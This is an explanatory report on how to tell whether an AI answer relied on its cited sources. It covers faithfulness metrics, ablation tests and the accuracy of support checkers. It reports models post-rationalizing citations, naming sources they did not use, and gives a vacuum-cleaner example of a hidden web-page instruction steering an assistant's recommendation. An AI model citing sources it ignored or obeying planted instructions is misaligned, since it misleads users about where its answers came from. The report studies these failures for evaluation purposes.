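# How to check which source an AI answer relies on: attribution methods, faithfulness metrics and their limits

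## What does it mean for an answer to rely on a source?

Source attribution is the task of finding out where the content of an AI system's answer came from. The task arises because many systems now fetch documents before answering a question. A search assistant fetches web pages, or a company's chatbot fetches its manuals, and a language model (a program that generates text) then writes a reply, often with numbered citations. The reply may draw on those documents, on what the model learned in training, or on both. The reader usually cannot tell which, because the text reads the same in each case.

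### How a model writes an answer

A language model repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model assigns a high probability to "Charles". Once that token joins the text, "Darwin" becomes very likely as the next one, and so on until the answer ends.

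These probabilities depend on the context and the weights. The context is all the text the model has as input at that moment: the instructions, the user's question, any documents, and the part of the answer already written. The weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much text can produce many facts without any document in its context. The facts it can produce this way are its memory, which research papers call parametric or in-weight knowledge.

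A model's memory stops at the date of training and leaves out private files, and its false statements have the same tone as its true ones. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual remedy. In the basic version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a search component takes the user's question, such as what year *The Magic Flute* premiered, and returns the most relevant passages from a collection. The system puts those passages into a prompt with the question and a line such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". The model then generates an answer from that prompt, token by token.

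Adding the retrieved passages to the context doesn't change the model's weights, which still hold what it learned in training. The probability of "1791" when the model generates the year is therefore a single number that depends on both the passages and the weights. A model whose training text covered Mozart thoroughly might give "1791" a high probability whatever the search component found.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product becomes tiny as answers get longer, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.2 and a log-probability of about −1.6. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable answer.

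Inside the model, the text passes through a stack of layers. A hidden state, or "hidden representation" in *Attention And Transformers* (Mueller, 2026), is the list of numbers that a layer outputs for one token. An attention head is a component within a layer that can move information from one token's position to another's (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2025). Attention is how a word in a retrieved passage affects a word in the answer.

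### Support, reliance and citation

Three questions apply to a sentence with a citation in an AI answer. Does the cited passage support the sentence, by stating or implying the same thing? Did the sentence depend on the passage, so that the model would have been less likely to write it without the passage? Which passage does the citation name? The answers need not match, though people often treat the three as a single question.

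An answer relies on a passage if the passage affected what the model wrote. This differs from support, which anyone who has both texts can check by comparing them. When a model cites as it writes, it generates the bracketed number in the same way as the rest of the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) therefore measures a model's tendency to cite by comparing its scores for an opening square bracket and for a full stop at the end of the answer. The paper's prompt forbids citing anything that did not come from the document, but a prompt is only more context and doesn't guarantee that the output will comply.

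*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to distinguish correctness from faithfulness. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers "Berlin". Its context includes Document 1, which contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2, which is about Berlin's night-life.

In the ideal case the model cites Document 1, which supports the answer, and it wrote "Berlin" because of what Document 1 contains.

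Now suppose the model cites Document 1 but "Berlin" came from memory. The document supports the answer but had no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, where the model attaches a citation to a passage that happens to agree with an answer it would have given anyway. The output is identical to the ideal case. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports a rate of roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

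The model might instead produce "Berlin" from memory and cite Document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there. The passage then neither supports the answer nor led the model to it. A reader who opens Document 2 will notice that the citation is bad.

The remaining combination is a passage that shaped the answer without supporting it. Document 2 would be an example if its mention of Berlin had led the model to the right city. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) considers a more troubling case, in which a model misinterprets a fact in its context and writes something false as a result. For example, a passage might describe Bonn as the capital of West Germany before reunification, and the model might answer "Bonn". No passage supports that answer, so a search for supporting text would find nothing, but anyone trying to explain the mistake would want to find the passage about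 Bonn.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the two kinds of search in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution is the search for a source that agrees with a statement, and contributive attribution is the search for a source that affected the model's output. If a different model had written the same sentence, the corroborating sources would be the same, as Worledge and colleagues point out, because corroboration does not involve the model. The contributing sources might be entirely different.

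Under Worledge and colleagues' contributive definition, a training document matters to the extent that a model trained without it would treat the output differently. In an appendix, they sketch an equivalent for documents in a prompt, which compares how the same model treats the output with and without the document in the prompt. This comparison takes far less compute because it requires no retraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set out to perform this kind of attribution.

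A faithful citation, as Wallat and colleagues define it, has to pass on both counts. They call a citation that links a statement to a document faithful if:

- the document is among those the model retrieved as context,
- the document supports the statement, and
- the document had a causal impact on the statement.

Support is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A citation to the misread passage about Bonn fails the test because the passage does not support the answer, even though the answer came from it. That seems right for a reader who wants to verify a claim. It is less useful for an engineer looking for the cause of an error, who needs to know only whether the answer relied on the passage.

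### The trouble with the word "faithfulness"

Evaluation tools also use "faithfulness" in a quite different sense. *Ragas* (2023), the paper behind the open-source toolkit of the same name for evaluating RAG systems, defines an answer as faithful to the context if its claims follow from that context. The toolkit's documentation page, *Faithfulness*, calculates the score as the number of claims in the answer that the context supports, divided by the total number of claims in the answer.

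The page's example is a question about when the first Super Bowl took place. The answer and the supplied passage both give January 15, 1967, and the score is a perfect 1.0. But many web pages give that date, and a model that ignored the passage and answered from memory would also score 1.0. The scorer receives only the question, the answer and the passage, so it can't detect whether the model used the passage.

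Other products use the word similarly. Amazon Bedrock's "Faithfulness" metric measures how well responses avoid hallucination with respect to the retrieved texts, according to AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance*. Databricks lists a metric of the same name for factual consistency with the retrieved context. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* puts the ratio of supported claims under explainability and transparency, although the ratio doesn't measure how an answer was produced.

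Researchers who study explanations of model behaviour have long used "faithful" in a different sense, to describe an explanation that accurately reflects the process that led to the output. Wallat and colleagues applied this sense to citations. So a vendor's faithfulness score of 0.95 and a researcher's finding that many citations are unfaithful can both be true of the same system. The rest of this report uses the terms below to keep the two senses apart.

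| Term | Meaning | Other names in papers and products |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | A unit of context, such as a document, a chunk or a sentence | Source, segment |
| Memory | What the model can produce from its weights without any passage | Parametric knowledge, in-weight knowledge |
| Support | The passage states or implies what the answer states | Groundedness, citation correctness, corroboration, "faithfulness" |
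| Reliance | The answer, or its probability, depended on the passage being there | Contribution, causal impact |
| Citation faithfulness | The citation names a passage that supports the statement and on which the statement relied | |
| Attribution score | A number that a method gives a passage to estimate how much it contributed to an answer | Importance score |

### Reliance as a counterfactual

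Saying that the answer "Berlin" relied on Document 1 means that without Document 1, the model would have written something else or given "Berlin" a lower probability. This is a claim about a situation that did not occur. Jurafsky and Martin use the exam terms "open-book" and "closed-book" to describe question answering. A student in an open-book exam might write "Berlin" because she looked it up or because she already knew it, and her written answer doesn't show which. To find out, someone would have to watch her work or have her retake the exam without the book.

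With a model the second sitting is easy to arrange, because the first run leaves no trace in the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the difference between the runs as a drop in log-probability. With *R* for the answer, *Q* for the question and *C* for the context, the drop for a single passage is:

log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without the passage, *Q*)

Reliance is a matter of degree when it is measured by how much an answer's log probability drops without the source. Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 with Document 1 in place. If removing the document lowers that to 0.3, the natural log of the probability drops by about 1.1. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the drop is about 0.02, and the document made hardly any difference.

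Careful human readers can't replace the second run, even when they agree with one another. In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators read the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, then labeled the origin of each statement. They attributed 87.0% of statements to the passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to the model's memory and 0.6% to the user's question. Their agreement was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

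But the annotators could judge only from the texts. They counted one statement, which gives the molecular formula of phenol, as memory because the passages mention only its molar mass. If a passage had also contained the formula, the same statement would have counted as coming from the passages, even though the model could evidently produce it without them. The 87.0% therefore measures support rather than reliance, however well the annotators agreed.

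A counterfactual also requires deciding what counts as a change. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters", only the wording has changed, so a test that compares meanings shows no contribution. If the new answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", information has been lost, so the source did contribute. A test based on log-probability can show an effect even when the meaning stays the same.

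Rerunning a model with altered evidence is also a limited test of reliance. *Search-G1* (2026), a paper on training models to search, treats an answer as reliant on evidence if the answer changes when the evidence is removed. But it cautions that when a fact is replaced instead, a changed answer may reflect reasoning from the evidence, superficial copying of whatever is in the context, or plain disruption.

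An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a model that used a document may still reach the same statement from other evidence or from memory after someone alters the document. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found that this is a serious problem for several attribution methods when passages repeat what the model learned in training.

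Van Dort and Heuss go further, concluding that faithfulness cannot be observed from inputs and outputs alone and that researchers must look inside the model. This is right for a single finished answer. It seems too strong if "outputs" includes what the model writes when someone changes its input, since those reruns give imperfect evidence of what the answer depends on.

The available checks fall into four kinds. Some compare the answer with the passages to test support. Some remove or replace a passage (ablation) and record what happens to the answer. Others read signals inside the model, such as its attention heads and hidden states, while it processes the text. The fourth kind, which takes the least effort, accepts the model's own citations without verifying them. A monitor is an automatic check of any of these kinds that runs during or after generation and reports on support or reliance.

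## Why evaluate source use as well as the answer?

Most tests of question-answering systems score only the answer, by comparing it with an answer key. A system can pass such a test while drawing its answers from somewhere other than the documents its operator supplied. This can be a fault even when every answer is right.

### Right answers from the wrong source

A model can give the correct answer and cite the right page even if it ignored that page. Suppose renewing a passport costs $130, and a model's training text and the government page in its context both give that figure. A model that uses the page and one that ignores it will both answer "$130" and cite the page. If the government then raises the fee to $150 and updates the page, the first model will answer "$150" and the second will still answer "$130".

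Keeping up with such changes is one of the main reasons to fetch documents. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users of a public website put a question to two anonymous AI systems and voted for the better reply. A model without web search did significantly worse than its search-equipped rivals. The model's outdated knowledge probably accounts for part of that gap, though topics it never learned would have the same effect.

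Source use also matters when an answer is wrong and someone has to fix the system. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe a traveler who asks an airline's chatbot whether she can claim a bereavement fare. The chatbot replies that she has 90 days. No such rule exists, and the airline refuses the refund. The story comes from a real case, in which Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's misinformation. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know where "90 days" came from:

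- If the model answered from memory with the correct policy in its context, the engineer might change the prompt, or train the model to give documents more weight.
- If the model used the policy but misread it, giving documents more weight won't help. A clearer policy page or a more capable model might.
- If the policy page contained the error, someone has to correct the page.
- If the search component never fetched the policy, the search needs fixing.

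The customer sees the same wrong answer each time. Brink and colleagues also found that models make more errors when they answer from the wrong source.

A document can also influence an answer in a way the user didn't intend. For example, a shopper might ask an AI assistant for a good vacuum cleaner, and one of the pages it fetches might contain a hidden instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain brand. The model recommends that brand and cites a magazine review that does praise it. The recommendation may be reasonable, but the hidden instruction determined which brand the model chose. Comparing the answer with the review would not reveal this, but removing the page with the hidden instruction and rerunning the model might.

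Text on a few websites can reach many AI answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) counted 17,211 citations from several AI search products. The Chinese product Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from 20 domains, and a fifth of them from one publishing platform, Baijiahao. DeepSeek's top 20 domains accounted for 20.5% of its citations. These figures measure how exposed each product is to a small set of sites. They aren't evidence of tampering, but they suggest which sites a tamperer would target first.

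### What citations do to readers' trust

A citation can make an answer more believable whether or not it supports the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every reply from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the links were randomly chosen from other people's questions.

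Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In the study's statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but using random links lowered it by 0.27, so answers with random links scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with no citations.

Even the valid links played no part in producing the chatbot's answers. The researchers ran each finished answer through Google and attached the top results, so the citations raised trust even though no answer had relied on them.

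In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) had 4,927 US adults rate real answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and inflation. Reference links raised trust by only 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing a good link with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference, but the researchers replaced only one link per answer, so many participants may not have noticed.

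Invented links are now rare, at 1–2% of citations according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). A more pressing concern is a citation to a real page that doesn't support the sentence, and users of Search Arena seem to have been lenient about those. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to label the citations in about 800 conversations as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting, then estimated how each kind related to users' votes. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage. Something else about heavily cited answers may explain this correlation.

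Expert readers appear to be more discriminating. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar voting platform for scientific questions, reports that voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, in which 102 researchers voted and could see the cited sources. They tended to prefer answers that had fewer citations but drew on a wider range of sources.

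Most people don't look at the sources, even when they are linked. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month in 2025. When a results page had an AI-generated summary, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits, counting only the first three links. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations for 9.8% of answers, where checking meant hovering over a number to see the web address.

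Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found somewhat higher rates in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, where they asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even though this task invites checking, the highest rates for any system were about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI in *When Should I Trust This?*, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true if people save their checking for questions that matter to them. In an experiment with 5,151 participants, Warren and colleagues also found that showing sources or confidence levels had a small effect on how people saw a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

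Frequent citation does not reliably indicate accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on news questions. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers, the second-highest rate, but ranked fifth in accuracy at 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third in accuracy at 93.7%. The paper found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy, though six systems are too few to rule one out.

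### Too little reliance and too much

The model that gave the outdated passport fee relied too little on its context, while the model that followed the hidden line relied on it too much. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,900 questions to test how models handle defective passages. Its prompt includes the instruction to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

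Some of the passages lack the answer. For example, one question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took transit in 2009, but the passage has those figures only for 2015. The correct response is "unknown", which the model is prompted to give in such cases. All 18 models did worse on these passages than on the original ones, by between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium dropped the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%.

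Other questions come with documents that contradict each other, for example about the tiger's name in *Life of Pi*. The correct response to these questions is "conflict". OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged about 89% on them, and the Phi-3 models about 6%.

The rest of the benchmark uses passages that contradict common knowledge. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage contains made-up evidence that wood is magnetic. The test counts the answer about magnetism as correct. GPT-4o got 96.3% of these school science questions right without a passage, but when given the false passages, it chose the answer its passage supported only 47.5% of the time.

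A model that answers "buoyant" has relied too little on the passage, given its instructions. The answer "carpooling" to the Dallas question is harder to interpret. The model may have relied too much on the passage by applying the 2015 figures to the wrong year, or it may have answered from memory or guessed. FaithEval scores only the answer, so it counts all of these as the same error.

Ming and colleagues considered only models released by September 10, 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the scores are best treated as historical. The benchmark also showed a drawback to the obvious remedy of telling models to watch for conflicting documents. With that instruction, accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

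Whether GPT-4o was wrong to stick with buoyancy depends on what the model was used for. It was wrong in FaithEval, because the prompt tells the model to use only the passage. But a student who asked a homework assistant the same question would want the true explanation, whatever the assistant had found on the web.

In some cases, a model should clearly rely on the passage over its memory. An airline's current policy document determines its refund policy, so any other rule the model remembers is irrelevant. The same applies to a recently updated fee or a question about what happens in a particular story. Memory deserves more weight when an unfamiliar web page contradicts something the model learned from thousands of sources. Often the most useful response is to report the disagreement.

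An attribution score measures how much an answer depended on a passage, but someone has to decide separately how much it should have. Suppose that removing the passage about magnetic wood causes a large drop in the log-probability of the answer "magnetic". In FaithEval, that drop is a sign that the model followed its instructions, while in the homework assistant it is a sign that a bad web page led the model to the wrong answer.

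Brink and colleagues suggest judging a model by whether it relied on the source that the user intended. This works well for an airline chatbot, where the intended source is obvious. It is much harder to apply to a search assistant that has fetched ten pages of mixed quality, because the user has probably never thought about which pages it should rely on.

### Is support enough?

A reader who wants to know whether a sentence is true can open the cited page. If the page supports the sentence and she trusts the page, it makes no difference to her whether the model read the page or remembered the fact. Historians sometimes write down a date from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and their footnotes are just as useful.

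A citation found after the answer is written may be better evidence than the source the model used. For example, a model might take a fact from a forum post, while a later search for supporting text finds an official report. Wallat and colleagues describe citations that a system adds after writing the answer as unfaithful by design, but that doesn't make them worse evidence for the claim. Checking whether a source supports a claim is also easier than checking whether the model relied on it.

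Experiments with readers partly support this view. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI system's answers, some right and some wrong. Clickable sources made participants more likely to accept the right answers and less likely to accept the wrong ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern with a data-analysis chatbot whose citations open a window showing the steps behind each claim. Citations made correct claims seem more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, than when there was no explanation.

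This argument does not help the airline's engineer. Checking support would flag "90 days" as unsupported by the policy, but it would not show whether the model misread the policy or ignored it. It would also miss the hidden line behind the vacuum cleaner recommendation, because the cited review is genuine.

In the case of the changing passport fee, the need for a test of reliance depends on when the operator checks the system. An automatic support check on every answer would catch "$130" as soon as the page gave $150. But if the operator tests only before launch, a support check would give no warning, because the page and the model's memory still match at that point. A test of reliance could reveal the problem before the fee changes.

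Some readers cannot check an answer against its source themselves. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where judging whether a document supports a statement can take a nuanced understanding of the document. A patient, for example, may be unable to tell whether a clinical trial report supports the advice an AI gives her. If she trusts the report, knowing that the advice relied on it would give her some reason to trust the advice. But a model can rely on a passage and still misread it, as in the earlier example about Bonn, so she also needs someone to have checked that the report supports the advice.

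The objection still holds for a reader who opens the page and understands it. The experiments on trust don't undermine it, because none of them compared supporting citations that the model had used with equally good ones that it hadn't. Ding and colleagues varied whether the links were relevant, Li and Aral varied whether they were valid, and Kim and colleagues varied whether there were any links. These experiments give reason to worry about citations that fail to support an answer. It is still unknown whether a citation that supports the answer but is post-rationalized leads readers to worse decisions.

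## How do text comparisons check support, and how accurate are they?

A support check needs only the answer and its sources, so anyone can run one on any AI system, including commercial products whose internal workings are secret. Most checks split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, pair it with one or more passages, and use a model to classify whether those passages imply the claim.

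### From an answer to a verdict

Splitting a sentence into claims matters because one sentence can combine facts from several places. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that says a company earned one million dollars in 2012 and two million in 2013. One document has the 2012 figure and another has the 2013 figure, so each supports only one of the sentence's two claims.

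Each claim also has to name what it is about. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) cite the statement "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" is. They collected examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and filtered out about 42% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own.

Facts can go missing when an answer is split into claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The researchers used a language model to split the summaries into claims and replace pronouns with full names. When two people compared 1,379 of these claims with the 100 summaries they came from, only 24 claims were faulty, but 273 facts, about one in six, were missing. If a missing fact was invented, the later steps can't catch it.

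The next decision is which passages to compare with each claim. If a sentence cites page 3 but only page 7 supports it, the sentence will fail a check against page 3 alone and pass a check against all the pages. The first check is right for testing citations, and the second for finding claims that none of the sources support.

The verdict can come from an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. Such models can be small; Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, for example, has 110 million parameters. The alternative is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model with a prompt that describes the task. A judge can explain its verdict, but it costs more to run and can draw on knowledge from its training. *HalluScan* (2026) prompts its judge to compare the answer with "general knowledge" as well as the context, so the judge could accept a true statement that appears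 in none of the passages.

Verdicts don't have to be a simple yes or no. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery use five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Counts as supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source directly states the claim | Yes |
| Vague | The sources support the claim only in broader terms | Yes |
| Ambiguous | The sources conflict with each other | No |
| Incorrect | A source contradicts the claim | No |
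| Omitted | No source addresses the claim | No |

For example, one summary said that the Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, so the claim counts as incorrect. Another summary said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned, so that claim counts as omitted.

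### Citation recall and precision

These checks developed from "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), a standard that Rashkin and colleagues set out for judging generated text. Xu and colleagues explain in their CiteEval paper that a sentence scores 1 under AIS if its cited sources, joined together, imply it, and 0 otherwise. An automatic version, Auto-AIS, uses an entailment model to decide.

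In 2023, Gao, Yen and colleagues applied the same idea in ALCE, a benchmark for models that write answers with citations. Ragas and the "faithfulness" metrics that Amazon and Databricks offer with their model services instead compare an answer with everything the system retrieved, cited or not.

ALCE scores citations on recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation contributes if its sentence is supported and the cited passage either supports the sentence alone or is needed because the other cited passages don't support it without that passage.

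Suppose an answer about *The Magic Flute* has four sentences. The first has two citations, and the others have one each. The first sentence says the opera premiered in 1791. Its first cited passage gives that date, but its second only describes the costumes. The passages cited for the second and third sentences support them, but the passage cited for the fourth doesn't support it.

Three of the four sentences are supported, so recall is 3/4. Precision is 3/5 because two of the five citations don't count. The one to the passage about costumes adds no support, and the one on the fourth sentence is attached to an unsupported sentence. If the costume passage had also contained the date 1791, its citation would have counted and precision would have been 4/5, because ALCE doesn't penalize an answer for citing two good sources for the same fact.

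High faithfulness scores don't guarantee a useful answer. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a model could avoid every unsupported statement by copying parts of the source.

### How often the checkers are right

Researchers test a checker by running it on answers that people have already labeled. Tamber and colleagues used four sets of summaries. AggreFact contains summaries by older models, and RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries by more recent ones. FaithBench is deliberately difficult and uses articles on which detectors had often disagreed.

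Each result below is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries that the checker flags and the share of good ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
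| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

FaithBench used HHEM and GPT-4o to find its difficult articles, so the test is unfair to both. But o3-mini was not used to find them and still scored only 63.3%.

A judge does much better with examples from the same article. FaithJudge, a method Tamber and colleagues propose, gives the judge other summaries of the article along with people's notes on their errors. With o3-mini as the judge, it flagged 322 of the 396 bad summaries in FaithBench and only 27 of the 203 good ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The method suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but it can't check a live answer to a new question, because nobody has annotated other answers to that question.

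*MARCH* (2026) describes another leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, as testing whether a single document fully supports a response. The leaderboard uses judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reduce the risk that a judge will favor its own answers. When Tamber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge, with one of the FACTS Grounding prompts, its balanced accuracy averaged 76.6% across the four sets.

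Results for question answering are no better. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. It caught 86% of the answers that contained unsupported material, but only 48% of its flags were correct. On TRIVIA+, a new dataset with longer passages, it caught 82%, and 60% of its flags were correct.

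Every checker tested had a lower F1 score on longer contexts. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, which is only two or three pages. A smaller model trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

That smaller model scored 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset of errors that a language model was asked to produce, but only 0.67 on the naturally occurring errors in RAGTruth. Deliberate errors are apparently much easier to recognize, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a product will work in practice.

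The wording of the judge's question also affects accuracy. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports how often a detector ranks a bad answer above a good one when given one of each. On RAGTruth, the rate was about 79% with a generic question about misbehavior and 88% with a question about faithfulness to the source.

### What the checkers miss

Small checkers have trouble with claims that require several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck, a checker with 7 billion parameters, scored 82.0 out of 100 on examples from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets that includes RAGTruth. MiniCheck scored only 59.3 on CoverBench, where checking a claim can mean working through a financial table. OpenAI's o1, with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 85.4 on the LLM-AggreFact examples and 75.1 on CoverBench.

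Checkers also tend to pass statements that are true but absent from the source. FaithBench's annotators labeled such additions "benign", and FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries in that category. This is a problem for checking source use, because a true detail that isn't in the article likely came from the summarizing model's memory.

Some apparent mistakes are faults in the human labels. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, about 16% in total. In one ambiguous case, a document about football refers to "United" and the claim refers to the "Red Devils". A reader would accept the claim if they knew that both names mean Manchester United, but might otherwise reject it.

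After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76.0 to 86.0, and MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth. The new scores are probably somewhat too high for language models, because the researchers reviewed only examples where at least one strong model disagreed with the original label. A correction could therefore only move the label closer to a model's verdict.

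The labels in other datasets have similar problems. *Just Ask Jev* describes a RAGTruth response that the dataset labels as free of errors, even though it adds "which killed 224 people", a figure absent from the source. The annotators Chen and colleagues trained for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed, so the final labels combine several votes.

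In *FACTUM* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with people about citations almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.68 compared with 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the comparison used only 100 judgments. Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may well do better. But once a judge is about as reliable as the human annotators, researchers can't measure further improvement by comparing its judgments with their labels.

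### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a company checks 900 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. Its detector catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15% of the others, roughly FaithJudge's rates on FaithBench. It would then flag 200 claims, 120 of them wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
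|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 700 | 900 |

Of the 200 flags, 80 (40%) are correct. Supported claims are so much more common that the 15% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the 80% of unsupported claims flagged correctly. If only 20 of the 900 claims were unsupported, about 11% of the flags would be correct.

The detector is still useful for deciding what to review. A person who reads the 200 flagged claims will find 80 unsupported ones, while 200 claims chosen at random would contain about 22. Among the claims that the detector passes, the share of unsupported ones falls to about 3%. But a system that automatically deleted every flagged claim would remove 120 supported claims along with the 80 unsupported ones.

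The share of flagged claims is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Here the detector flags 22% of claims, twice the true rate of 11%. Anyone who knows how often the detector errs can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, that gives (0.222 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or 0.11.

The correction works only if the detector's error rates are the same on the new material as they were in testing. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found that automatic metrics' errors in estimating accuracy vary from one AI system to another. A detector might therefore rank one product above another because it makes different mistakes on each product's writing style.

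### Is a supporting citation always a good one?

According to Xu and colleagues, even a perfect entailment model would be a poor way to evaluate citations. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science-fiction film. The citation gets a full score because the script supports the statement, although a physics book or an encyclopedia would be more credible. An AIS-style metric is based only on the cited source, so it can't show that the model could have cited a better one.

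The same metrics can also score answers too low. A citation that supports half of a sentence may get the lowest precision score, even if no retrieved passage supports the rest and the citation still helps the reader. A sentence that only restates the user's question needs no source, but some metrics lower the answer's score for not citing one.

CiteEval, their alternative, takes into account the question, the whole answer and every retrieved passage. It first sets aside statements that don't come from the passages. For the rest, it lists edits that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one, then gives a rating from 1 to 5. Human annotators followed the same procedure. They kept a citation as it was in about 68% of their decisions, and their most common change was to add missing evidence.

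The automatic version of CiteEval correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.41 for the recall score from Auto-AIS. Much of that gap may come from the older entailment model Auto-AIS used, since a similar recall score computed with GPT-4o reached 0.61. The comparison also favored CiteEval because the people rating the citations followed the guidelines the metric is based on.

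The objection about the film script is sound regardless of these numbers. But CiteEval is hard for outside auditors to use on commercial search products, because it requires all the retrieved passages and these products usually show only the ones they cite. Auditors therefore have to work with the cited pages.

### Audits of AI search products

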